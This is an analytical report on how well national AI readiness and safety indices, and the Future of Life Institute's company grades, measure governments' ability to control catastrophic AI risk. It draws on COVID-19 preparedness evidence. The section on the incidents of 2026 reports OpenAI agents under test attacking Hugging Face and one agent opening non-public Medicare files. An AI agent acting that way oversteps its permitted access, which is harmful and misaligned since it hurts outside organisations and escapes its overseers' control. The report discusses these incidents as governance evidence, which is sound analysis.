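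*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most convincing explanation of this pattern. Across the 59 countries it studied, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the paper separated advanced from emerging economies, the relation within each group was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and also had fewer excess deaths, which is enough to produce a correlation across the whole sample. The sample leans towards richer countries, and the two groups are small enough that a modest effect could easily be missed. Still, the index seems to have been much better at distinguishing rich countries from poor ones than at distinguishing between similar countries.

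### What follows for AI

The Global Health Security Index was designed to measure preparedness for epidemics and pandemics, yet its scores had at best a modest relation to countries' COVID-19 outcomes. Hardly any of the indicators in the AI indices describe control of catastrophic risk, so the indices could predict it only if countries that do well on adoption or ethics were also good at controlling such risk. That may be true to some extent, but the pandemic gives little reason to assume it without evidence.

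COVID-19 also tested only part of preparedness. The virus emerged in one country, and the studies compare how well the others coped once it arrived. They can't show whether countries with high prevention scores are less likely to start a pandemic. Prevention matters more than response for frontier AI, because most of the hope lies in acting before a developer finishes or releases a dangerous model. So even if high scores on the health index had predicted better responses to COVID-19, that would not have shown whether an index can predict successful prevention.

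An index that covers 195 countries can correlate fairly well with outcomes overall because countries like Denmark and Chad differ so much, but still be no help in comparing the United States with China or the United Kingdom. Repeating the pandemic studies on only the countries that matter most would be hard because there are so few of them. With 183 countries, a correlation of about 0.15 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If only five countries had frontier developers, the correlation would have to be about 0.88.

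Countries without such developers still matter, because they may be victims of a catastrophe and will have to respond to it. The indices' wide coverage is therefore a problem mainly when readers treat the score as a measure of prevention. One possible remedy is to give more weight to countries with more frontier compute, but this has its own problems.

The American case shows how averaging can hide a weakness. Among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied, the United States had the highest overall score but ranked only 30th on risk environment, the category most closely related to deaths, with a correlation of −0.59. It ranked 41st when they ordered the countries from the lowest death ratio to the highest. Good laboratories and written plans offset the weakness in the overall score but not in the pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues blame the poor American response on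 states that went their own ways, rules that delayed testing equipment, and mixed messages to the public.

Reading the categories separately would have helped only a little. In 2019 the United States ranked 19th of 195 on risk environment, which was too high to serve as much of a warning. The category scores of an AI index could mislead in the same way. If no indicator covers whether a government has the power to halt training, lacking that power can't lower any category score. Some scoring methods stop strong items from offsetting weak ones, but they work only on items that have been measured.

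The evidence about written plans is less clear. Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with a national emergency plan tended to have a lower death ratio (a correlation of −0.23), while the correlations for exercising plans (−0.12) and for emergency operations (−0.03) were indistinguishable from zero. One might expect exercises to predict more than written plans, but this result doesn't show that drills are useless. The health index, like most AI indices, relies on public sources, so the researchers who scored the exercises also had to rely on what governments had published. Once income was held constant, the correlation for written plans was also indistinguishable from zero, which may be because rich, well-run countries publish more plans.

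Goldschmidt argues that a preparedness score can be valid only if its makers can forecast what a government will do, not just what it is able to do, and he doubts that anyone can make that forecast. A statute may give an official the power to stop a training run, but readers can't tell from it whether the official would use that power on limited evidence and against the wishes of a company that the rest of the government wants to succeed.

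Because no AI catastrophe has happened, neither publishers nor critics can show whether the Government AI Readiness Index predicts control of catastrophic risk. A first catastrophe might not settle the question either. If it began with one developer in one country, it would test only one government's ability to prevent it, and a single case can't give a correlation. The dispute over COVID-19 has lasted six years even with more than 170 countries to compare.

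### The incidents of 2026

Without a catastrophe, smaller incidents offer a weaker test. Two in 2026 involved OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

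The other incident happened in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September.

These events are evidence against treating a high readiness score as a sign of protection. The United States, where OpenAI is based, ranks first in the Government AI Readiness Index. Australia ranks ninth, and Iida and colleagues give it full marks for Policy Capacity and the fourth-highest Resilience score in the world, 82.94. Neither score measures whether Australian officials would notice a foreign company's agent in a government system, or how soon the company would have to tell them.

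The incidents still can't be used to grade countries. Australia may well deserve its 100 for national AI policy, and a country with a much lower score may have had the same kind of intrusion without knowing it yet. It also isn't clear which country's regime the Medicare case tests, since the developer was in one country and the files were in another.

The number of incidents that a country records depends on at least three things:

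recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × detection rate

The number of incidents a country records depends on its exposure (the number of occasions on which something could go wrong), its failure rate, and the share of failures that somebody notices. Only the failure rate comes close to measuring the quality of safeguards. Suppose developers in one country run 1,000 risky tests a year, one in 100 goes wrong, and somebody notices 90% of the failures. That country records 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 9 incidents. In another country, developers run 20 such tests, one in ten goes wrong, and somebody notices half of the failures, so the country records 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 incident. The first country records nine times as many incidents, although its tests go wrong a tenth as often.

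These numbers are invented, but both distortions occurred during COVID-19. The date a country found its first case depended more on air travel from China than on preparedness, and better-prepared countries reported a larger share of their deaths. Recorded AI incidents will likewise be concentrated in countries with AI developers, attractive targets, and people competent enough to notice incidents. A ranking by incident count would put the United States near the bottom almost regardless of how it governs AI.

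Incidents are more useful when studied individually. An investigator can ask who noticed the intrusion, who had a duty to report it, and whether any official could have made the company stop. For Australia, the answers would be better evidence of its control of AI than its ninth-place ranking, though they would come from one case and might not apply to others.

### State capacity and ethics regulators

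The best reply to this argument is that how a state handles an emergency depends mostly on how well it works in general. A government that collects taxes honestly and runs its hospitals properly may also cope with an AI disaster that nobody planned for. If so, a broad index could be informative even without mentioning catastrophe.

Evidence from the pandemic supports this reply. Among the measures Ledesma and colleagues tested, government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with the death ratio, at −0.60, and the relation held after they adjusted for income. Its category, risk environment, was the only one that remained associated with deaths under all three sets of death estimates. Jang and colleagues also found that this category contributed most to predicted deaths in 2021. Bollyky and colleagues provide weaker support, since corruption is the only governance measure they report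 as related to infections. But they had already adjusted for income, which may have removed some of the effect of good government.

If general capacity is what carries over, the most useful part of the Global Index on Responsible AI may be its adjustment for the quality of a country's institutions. Readers could get most of the ratings used in that adjustment directly from the World Bank. To justify its 1,862 questions about AI, the index would need to predict something beyond what those ratings already predict, just as the health index needed to do better than national income.

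Capacity is also likely to help more with response than with prevention. During the pandemic, governments mostly did things they already had the authority to do, such as opening hospital wards and buying vaccines. Finland and New Zealand are well run, but neither has that kind of authority over a training run in California.

Another reply is that a law about bias or privacy creates a regulator with staff, investigators and a habit of demanding documents from technology companies, and a legislature can later give that regulator graver risks to deal with. Expanding an existing regulator is much faster than founding one in a crisis. The EU's AI Act developed somewhat like this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as in hiring and policing, and legislators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024.

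If this is the usual path, a high score on a responsible-AI index could be an early sign that a country will later control catastrophic risk. It would be a weak sign, because that work needs people with different skills. Someone who can show that a hiring system discriminates against women may not know how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A regulator may also have years of ethics work ahead of it and not want to take on more.

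Ethics regulators sometimes have stronger powers than their subject would lead you to expect. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. Few governments have acted so abruptly against a frontier developer. But the order only kept a finished product from users in Italy. OpenAI kept running ChatGPT in other countries and was still free to train its next model.

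## Has any national index tried to score catastrophic risk?

One national index, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), has tried to score catastrophic risk. A Chinese team led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published it on 7 February 2025, three days before an international AI summit in Paris. It scores 40 countries on six pillars. The sixth, "existential safety preemption", covers what governments and companies have planned against AI that could threaten humanity's survival. None of the indices described so far has a pillar on that subject.

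| Pillar | What earns points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Good cybersecurity and few recorded AI safety incidents | ITU cybersecurity index; OECD incidents monitor |
| National institutions | A national AI safety institute, network, laboratory or consortium | Public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws related to AI safety; technical and policy frameworks | Public information |
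| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | Databases of computer science papers and patents |
| International participation | Taking part in ten declarations, commitments and meetings | A count of participations |
| Existential safety preemption | A government strategy on existential risk (60%) and companies' strategies (40%) | The team's own assessment; company grades from 2024 |

The index doesn't list its pillar weights. Its parent, the AGILE Index, uses simple averages. The calculations below assume that this index does too, so each pillar counts for a sixth of the total.

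The United States scores highest with 76.0 points, followed by the UK (74.6), China (72.7), South Korea (70.3), Japan (66.6), Singapore (65.1) and Canada (60.1). The next five countries score between 54.5 and 40.2. After a gap of 12 points, the other 28 score between 27.9 and 15.8. Denmark, which ranks first for Resilience in the Oxford Insights index, is 37th.

### What earns the points

The ranking depends heavily on which countries have AI safety institutions. The team found them in nine countries, including all of the top eight. The ninth is Argentina, which ranks 13th, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, although it took part in none of the ten international activities and has no entry in the list of laws and frameworks. The Argentine government announced its institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, as a tool against cybercrime. Fighting cybercrime is a different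 job from testing whether AI models are dangerous. If the unit earned full marks, it accounts for 16.7 of Argentina's 27.9 points, and the country would be last without it.

The laws have a similar problem, since most of them deal with cybersecurity and information security, as the *Global Index for AI Safety* acknowledges. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats, and the British one is the Online Safety Act, which is mainly about harmful online content. France and the Netherlands get no credit for a law, even though the EU's AI Act had entered into force six months earlier. The AGILE Index does count the AI Act for EU members. The *Global Index* is also slightly inconsistent, as its main text names New Zealand as having both a law and a framework, but its appendix shows no law for New Zealand and both for Singapore.

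For the research pillar, the team identified safety papers by keywords chosen with the help of an international scientific report and the AI model DeepSeek-R1. China had 9,521 papers and the United States 9,319, together more than half of the total. The papers cover 13 topics, including privacy, bias and reliability. "Control and agent safety", the topic that sounds closest to loss of control, appears to have the fewest papers. A large research community gives a government people it could hire to test models, but publishing papers doesn't give officials any power over developers.

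Participation is even weaker evidence. Five of the ten activities involve governments, and two of those five concern military AI. Another of the ten is a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that individual scientists and executives signed in 2023. Poland and Portugal get credit only for that statement. Even the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed to at the first AI safety summit, doesn't require any of them to regulate developers.

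The governance environment pillar lowers a country's score when the OECD monitor records more incidents there. The monitor's total rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. Because the monitor depends on news reports, a country with a diligent press can score lower than one where failures go unreported.

### The existential-safety pillar

All 40 governments score zero on the government part of this pillar, where the appendix lists "Currently None". The appendix says the score depends on a government's strategic approach to existential risk, but doesn't specify whether a published plan would be enough or whether the government would also need a budget, staff or legal powers.

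The company part uses grades that the Future of Life Institute gave six companies in 2024 for their existential safety strategies. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The six companies are in three countries, so a country without one of them presumably scores zero on the whole pillar.

| Country | Company grades | Estimated pillar score | Estimated points in the total |
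|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic D+, OpenAI D−, xAI F, Meta F | 4.7 (average grade) or 12.1 (best grade) | 0.8 or 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind D | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| China | Zhipu AI F | 0 | 0 |
| The other 37 | None | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are estimates because the index gives no formula for turning grades into points. They use the American grade scale, on which A+ is 4.3, D is 1.0 and F is 0. For the UK:

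pillar score = 0.40 × (1.0 / 4.3) × 100 = 9.3

points in the total = 9.3 / 6 = 1.6

The only pillar about existential risk therefore adds at most about two points to any country's total, and dropping it would leave the top three in the same order. It does affect the gap between the UK and China, which is only 1.9 points. Most of that gap comes from DeepMind's D, and DeepMind belongs to an American company. The team seems to have counted Google as American in the participation pillar, where the UK gets no credit for safety commitments that Google signed in 2024, but its subsidiary DeepMind as British in the existential risk pillar.

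The pillar could have much more influence if any government scored on it. Full marks for the government part would add ten points to a country's total, enough to lift South Korea from fourth place to first. But those points are for strategy, so a government could conceivably earn them with a well-written plan even if it had no right to enter a data center.

The team concludes that every country lacks planning for existential risk, which is the most useful finding in the index. The team deserves credit for giving every country a zero when it could have given partial marks for general AI strategies. But the finding is hard to check without knowing what the team would have accepted. Because all 40 governments get zero, the index also doesn't show which of them are closer to having a strategy, though they already differed at the time. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD.AI website,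 reports that the British institute's mission is to minimize surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and that the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and punish them. The team may have had good reasons to treat neither as an existential-risk strategy.

Newer company grades would hardly change the totals, because the best grade for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is still a D+.

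### How China fares

The publishers are Chinese institutes with state funding, so China's third place deserves a closer look. The pillar has one dimension each for government, industry, and academia and civil society. China's government had joined only two of the five government activities, while its companies and scientists had taken part in all five of the other activities. If the team averaged the three dimensions, the government's record determines only a third of the score.

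Three of the ten activities are meetings in one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together scientists from China and Western countries. Counting each meeting separately gives China seven activities out of ten, level with France and South Korea. Without the three meetings, China would have four out of seven, behind Germany and the Netherlands, which would have five each.

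Other choices went against China. The team used an American nonprofit's grades, which gave the only Chinese company on the list an F. It also put two rival powers ahead of its own country. Deliberate bias towards China is unlikely on this evidence, although a team in Washington might well have chosen a different list of meetings.

### The AGILE Index

The AGILE Index 2025, which Zeng and colleagues released five months later, is the broader of the two and much less concerned with catastrophe. It covers 40 countries with 43 indicators in 17 dimensions under four pillars: AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments, and the effectiveness of governance. (It ranks China first and the United States second.)

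Many of the indicators on instruments are yes-or-no questions. A country gets 100 points if it has a national AI strategy, for example, and 0 if it doesn't. A comprehensive AI law in force earns 100 and a published draft earns 50. South Korea got 50 because its law had passed but not yet taken effect. For figures such as the number of patents, the basic formula is:

score = 25 × (x − mean) / standard deviation + 50

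Scores below 0 become 0, and scores above 100 become 100. A country at the average gets 50, however good or bad that average is.

Zeng and colleagues take simple averages at each level, from indicators to dimensions, pillars and the total. The indicator on AI safety and security papers is one of three in its dimension, which is one of five in its pillar, which is one of four, so its nominal weight is about 1.7 percent (1/3 × 1/5 × 1/4). Acceptance of AI by the public and companies is a dimension of its own, worth 5 percent, so a country can gain more from that acceptance than from research on AI safety and security.

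When a dimension has no data for a country, Zeng and colleagues use the country's score for the pillar that dimension belongs to. This is reasonable when a survey is missing, but it would work poorly for missing information about emergency powers, because it would assume that a government with good AI policies in general also has those powers.

The AGILE Index's best idea is that the level of governance should match the level of development. For frontier AI, this would mean that a country with more powerful developers needs stronger oversight. Zeng and colleagues use the principle to sort countries into types, and call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because AI development there is ahead of the rules. But the total score doesn't follow the principle. A country that scores 90 for development and 50 for governance instruments gets the same average as one with those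 scores reversed, although the first has far more to control and weaker tools to control it with. Subtracting the development score from the instruments score would show the shortfall.

### The 2026 successor

Neither index seems to have had a 2026 edition. Much of the same team instead wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, published in November. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report assesses how ready 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, using six dimensions, 22 secondary indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026.

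This index comes closer to measuring control than either of the earlier ones. Its indicators include whether a country can limit what AI systems may do and whether it has a system for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for either. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical testing, verifying compliance and accountability. The World Internet Conference also found clear gaps in emergency response and joint exercises between countries.

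That pattern fits the suspicion that governments find it easier to set up an institution than to give it something to enforce. It also suggests that the 2025 index overrated the top countries by giving so many points for institutions.

The assessment leaves out military AI and, like most of the other indices, can miss what a government does in secret. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and other companies that build AI models contributed to the work or commented on it. The World Internet Conference says readers shouldn't treat the results as a ranking or a judgment of any country. This caution is understandable because the organization needs governments to cooperate, but it gives a government with a poor result less reason to be embarrassed.

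The other Chinese index of 2026, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan, scores capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. None of the four is specifically about catastrophic risk.

### Scorecards of other things

Beyond these, there is very little. Several scorecards deal with frontier safety, but they grade proposals, policies or companies.

The earliest attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023), which came out just before the first AI safety summit. The *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023) shows the results as ticks and crosses on 12 questions. The draft EU AI Act got eight ticks, Chinese AI policy seven, President Biden's executive order six and the British government's suggested safety processes five. On the six questions about binding duties, such as registration, outside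 audits and limits on computing power, the EU got three ticks, China two, the United States one and the UK none. Most of the UK's ticks were for exempting nothing and for not calling for AI to replace humanity.

The binding questions are good and could be asked of any government. But the scorecard compares texts, several of which were drafts or open letters, and people can promise anything in an open letter. A call to shut down AI development got all 12 ticks, and the Future of Life Institute's own proposal got 11.

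*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a finer scale. It scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and only 2 percent of the 609 scores were 3s, nearly all of them for EU laws. Crisis coordination and the monitoring of deceptive AI got almost no points in any document. A weakness of the scale is that detailed promises get 2 points even if nobody can enforce them, which is why Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control and the EU AI Act 1.3. One person also assigned all the scores, though the post includes the excerpts and reasons behind them.

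The ITU describes a civil society tracker that checked whether companies had kept the promises they made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. After the February 2025 deadline, six had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The tracker doesn't grade the governments that attended.

Comparisons of AI safety institutes come closest to describing what states can do, but they don't include scores. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, compares the Japanese, British and American institutes with similar bodies in Canada, France, Singapore and the EU. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists the institutes' roles, partners and funding. It reports $37 million in setup funding for Singapore's institute and marks the French figure as unclear.

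*AI Safety Institutes* (2024) draws the most useful distinction, between legally guaranteed and voluntary access to models. At the time, the EU's AI Office had a legal guarantee of access, while institutes elsewhere often depended on what companies agreed to show them. An institute might also be able to examine a model's internal workings or only send it questions, and it might see the model before or after the developer had adjusted its behavior. The *Global Index for AI Safety* has only one dimension in its national institutions pillar, and its published method doesn't score any of these differences separately.

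## Can the Future of Life Institute's company ratings be a model for rating states?

The only existential-safety points in the *Global Index for AI Safety* came from the Future of Life Institute's grades for companies. The institute has graded frontier developers since 2024 and now does so twice a year. Its reviewers ask directly about catastrophic risk, so their method is an obvious candidate for grading governments.

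As of late August 2026, the latest edition the Future of Life Institute listed was Summer 2026, from July. If the institute keeps to its schedule, the next is due around December.

### From evidence to a letter grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies, mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April and whether they were still investing in frontier AI. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains.

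| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for identifying and reducing risks | B− |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
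| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying | B+ |

Most of the evidence comes from public documents, such as the reports that companies publish with new models. The institute also emailed each of the nine companies 35 questions on subjects they rarely write about, such as how they use their models internally. Five of the companies answered.

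The staff arranged all this in grading sheets for seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well. Each sheet describes what the grades mean. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, a C means partial tests with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The institute wanted absolute standards so that it would expect the same of every company, whatever its size or location.

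The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so that experts can emphasize what they consider most critical.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0. A domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the total is the average of the six domain scores. The Future of Life Institute printed the domain scores as numbers in its Winter 2025 edition. Anthropic's total there was:

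(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 2.67

That is a C+, because it lies between 2.3 (C+) and 2.7 (B−).

### A leader with a D+

| Company | Winter 2025 total | Summer 2026 total | Existential Safety, Summer 2026 | Answered the survey? (Winter, Summer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes, yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes, yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D | Yes, yes |
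| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F | No, yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | F | Yes, yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F | No, no |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | Yes, no |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | No, no |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | F | Not included, no |

Anthropic ranks first with a C+, although its grade for existential safety is a D+, which means a domain score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. If every reviewer had given it zero in that domain, its total would have fallen by a sixth of its actual domain score, from 2.66 to no lower than about 2.38 (2.66 − 1.7/6). It would still have ranked first with a C+. This is another example of compensation, in which a good record on disclosure makes up for the lack of a credible plan to control advanced AI.

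*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes the questions Anthropic faces about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Yet Anthropic's B− in Current Harms was the best grade any company got in that category. The reviewers criticized its military work, but military use is only one of the category's nine indicators.

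The top three companies' total scores barely changed between the two editions. The institute reports that in the same period Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable alternative. Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B−, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

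The reviewers may have thought that the rest of Anthropic's framework had improved enough to outweigh the lost pledge. They judged the framework the most detailed of all, with defined risk tiers and outside review. But a reader who saw only the grade might conclude that the company's commitments had become stronger. A national index could mislead readers in the same way if it raised the score of a government that gave up its power to halt training and published three new strategies in the same year.

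Small changes can also look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its total slipped by 0.03 and crossed the line at 2.3 (the institute's own text still calls it a C+ in one place). If three reviewers graded a domain, one of them could cause a drop of that size by giving a C− instead of a C+:

(2.3 − 1.7) / 3 / 6 = 0.033

Comparisons over time have other problems. Two reviewers left after the Winter edition and one joined, and the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on serious incidents and military use. The absolute standards can also change, since an A in Risk Assessment requires "state-of-the-art" tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in that domain, which could mean that their testing got worse or that reviewers now expect more.

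### What the grades leave out

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a domain score of 2.0 came from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F. The published comments show that reviewers disagree. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found almost nothing to evaluate under governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with in their work, but the institute could show the spread of grades without naming anyone.

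Reviewers are free to choose their own weights, so two who agree on every fact can give different grades if one cares most about pause commitments and the other about thorough documentation. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

A bigger problem is that most of the evidence comes from the companies. The institute writes that it can't verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". When a company says little about safety, the institute also finds it hard to tell whether the company is doing little or just not disclosing its work.

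The grades partly measure a company's willingness to talk to the institute. In both editions, the five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Meta answered for the first time in 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. This doesn't prove that not answering lowers a company's grade. A developer that takes safety seriously is probably more likely to answer. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

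Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing depend on how a company responds to the institute itself. They record whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, each would determine only about 1.7 percent of the total score, so neither would explain much of the ranking. Still, a publisher that gives credit for endorsing its own campaign is easy to dismiss, and a government with a bad grade would have even more reason than a company to dismiss it.

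The most serious gap for catastrophic risk is the security of model weights. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their AI systems. This is a poor substitute, because a developer may carefully test whether its model can break into other people's computers and still leave its own poorly secured.

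Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, made a different objection. It told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It has a point about some indicators, such as whether a developer prevents users from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once they have the weights. But if safeguards are easy to remove, a lower score reflects a real risk. Mistral could also publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models. Z.ai, which also makes the weights of its frontier model public, came fifth.

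Among the eight companies with results, Mistral's model had the worst overall result in each of the four collections of safety benchmarks the institute used, so silence doesn't fully explain the company's last place either.

### Company grades as national grades

The simplest way to rate states would be to average the grades of their companies. If Google DeepMind counts as British, the Summer 2026 totals put the UK first with 2.01, followed by the United States with 1.73, China with 0.74 and France with 0.33. The UK's score comes entirely from DeepMind, which is American-owned. If DeepMind counts as American, the United States gets 1.78 and the UK has no score.

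A country's lowest company grade may also matter more than its average, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Rated this way, the United States would score 0.65, which is xAI's grade.

The American companies' grades also differ too much for national policy to explain the spread. Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, although both operate under the same federal government. That gap is larger than the one between OpenAI and Mistral, which are based on different continents. The differences must come largely from the companies' own choices.

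The institute calls the European case a "dissonance" because the European Union leads in regulating AI safety while its top developer, Mistral, came last. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that he was very disappointed by this and that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a survey response.

The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers its models there, wherever it is based, so they can affect American companies' grades as well as Mistral's. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. If European law prompted some of that work, the EU deserves part of the credit for grades that a national average would credit to the United States. Mistral's F may partly reflect how the EU enforces its rules, but a single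 company that didn't answer a survey is weak evidence for judging a regulator.

Chinese companies' grades reflect the state's work more directly. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and the institute writes that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". In the Winter edition, reviewers praised practices that Chinese law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. An index that scored China's laws and then added Chinese companies' grades would count some of those rules twice.

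The reviewers also objected to companies leaving existential safety entirely to the government, calling this "complete passivity". That is a fair criticism of a company, but someone grading the state might see it differently, since most governments want developers to do what regulators demand. That grader should mainly ask whether the regulator demands the right things. According to the institute's grading sheets, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. The city of Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its rule doesn't apply to the models of any of these three companies.

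### The same method with governments

The institute's method is more useful to a national index than its grades are. A national index should be able to give every government an F, so absolute standards would be a clear improvement on the min-max formula. That formula would give Anthropic 100 out of 100 and OpenAI about 84 if it were applied to the nine totals. The institute uses an absolute scale, which allows it to conclude that the whole industry is failing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) quotes its verdict on the Winter results, that major companies were "far short of emerging global standards".

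A separate grade for existential safety would also work well in ratings of states. In the company ratings, readers who distrust the total can look at that domain alone and see that the leading companies got a D+.

The published grading sheets may be the most valuable part of the company ratings. They define each indicator, explain why it matters and set out the evidence on each company, so a reader can challenge a grade. They also cover some government policy, summarizing Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and recent American state laws to put the companies' conduct in context. The summary of Chinese regulation shows why someone rating states shouldn't rely on whether a document is formally binding. One national standard for generative AI security is voluntary and carries no penalties, but regulators use it to judge whether companies comply with rules that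 do carry penalties.

The indicators would need much more work to rate states, because they cover what a company does with its own models, and a state's rating should depend on what it can make developers do.

| Question about a company | Closest question about a state |
|---|---|
| Does it test its models for dangerous capabilities? | Can a public body run or demand such tests, and does it have people who know how? |
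| Can outsiders test a model before release? | Does the law guarantee officials that access? |
| Who can halt a deployment? | Which official can order a halt, and who can overrule that official? |
| Does it have a whistleblowing policy? | Does the law protect employees who warn the authorities? |
| Has it promised to report serious incidents? | Must developers report them, and what happens if they don't? |
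| How does its model perform on safety benchmarks? | No direct counterpart |

Some of the institute's questions apply well to states, as the third row shows. Its reviewers object that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group, and that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes. A state has the same weakness if a minister can overrule its AI regulator.

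Some of the evidence would be easier to get for states, because statutes are public, whereas outsiders can't easily check how a company stores its model weights. But it would be harder to find out how governments use their powers, since much of their work on dangerous models is secret. The institute's sheets record that British and American government bodies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, and that the British one also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in a simulated attack on a corporate network, but the source in each case is the developer's own report. An index of states would therefore depend partly on companies for information about their overseers, and those reports don't show whether the officials could have insisted on the tests.

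A survey of governments might help, but some could refuse to answer. The institute's index suffered limited damage when four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, but an index of states would lack the inside information it needed most if the United States and China declined. A state index should at least record such cases as unknown, because an F for a secretive government would combine a judgement about its safeguards with one about its openness.

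Finding reviewers would also be harder, because many of the people who understand how a state oversees AI have worked for or advised one. The institute chose its panelists partly because they had no conflicts of interest. One of them, David Krueger, was a founding research director of the British government's AI security institute. Another, Yi Zeng, who led the *Global Index for AI Safety*, has served on a national committee on AI governance in China. Neither role would normally disqualify someone from grading OpenAI, but readers would doubt Krueger's grade for the UK or Zeng's for China.

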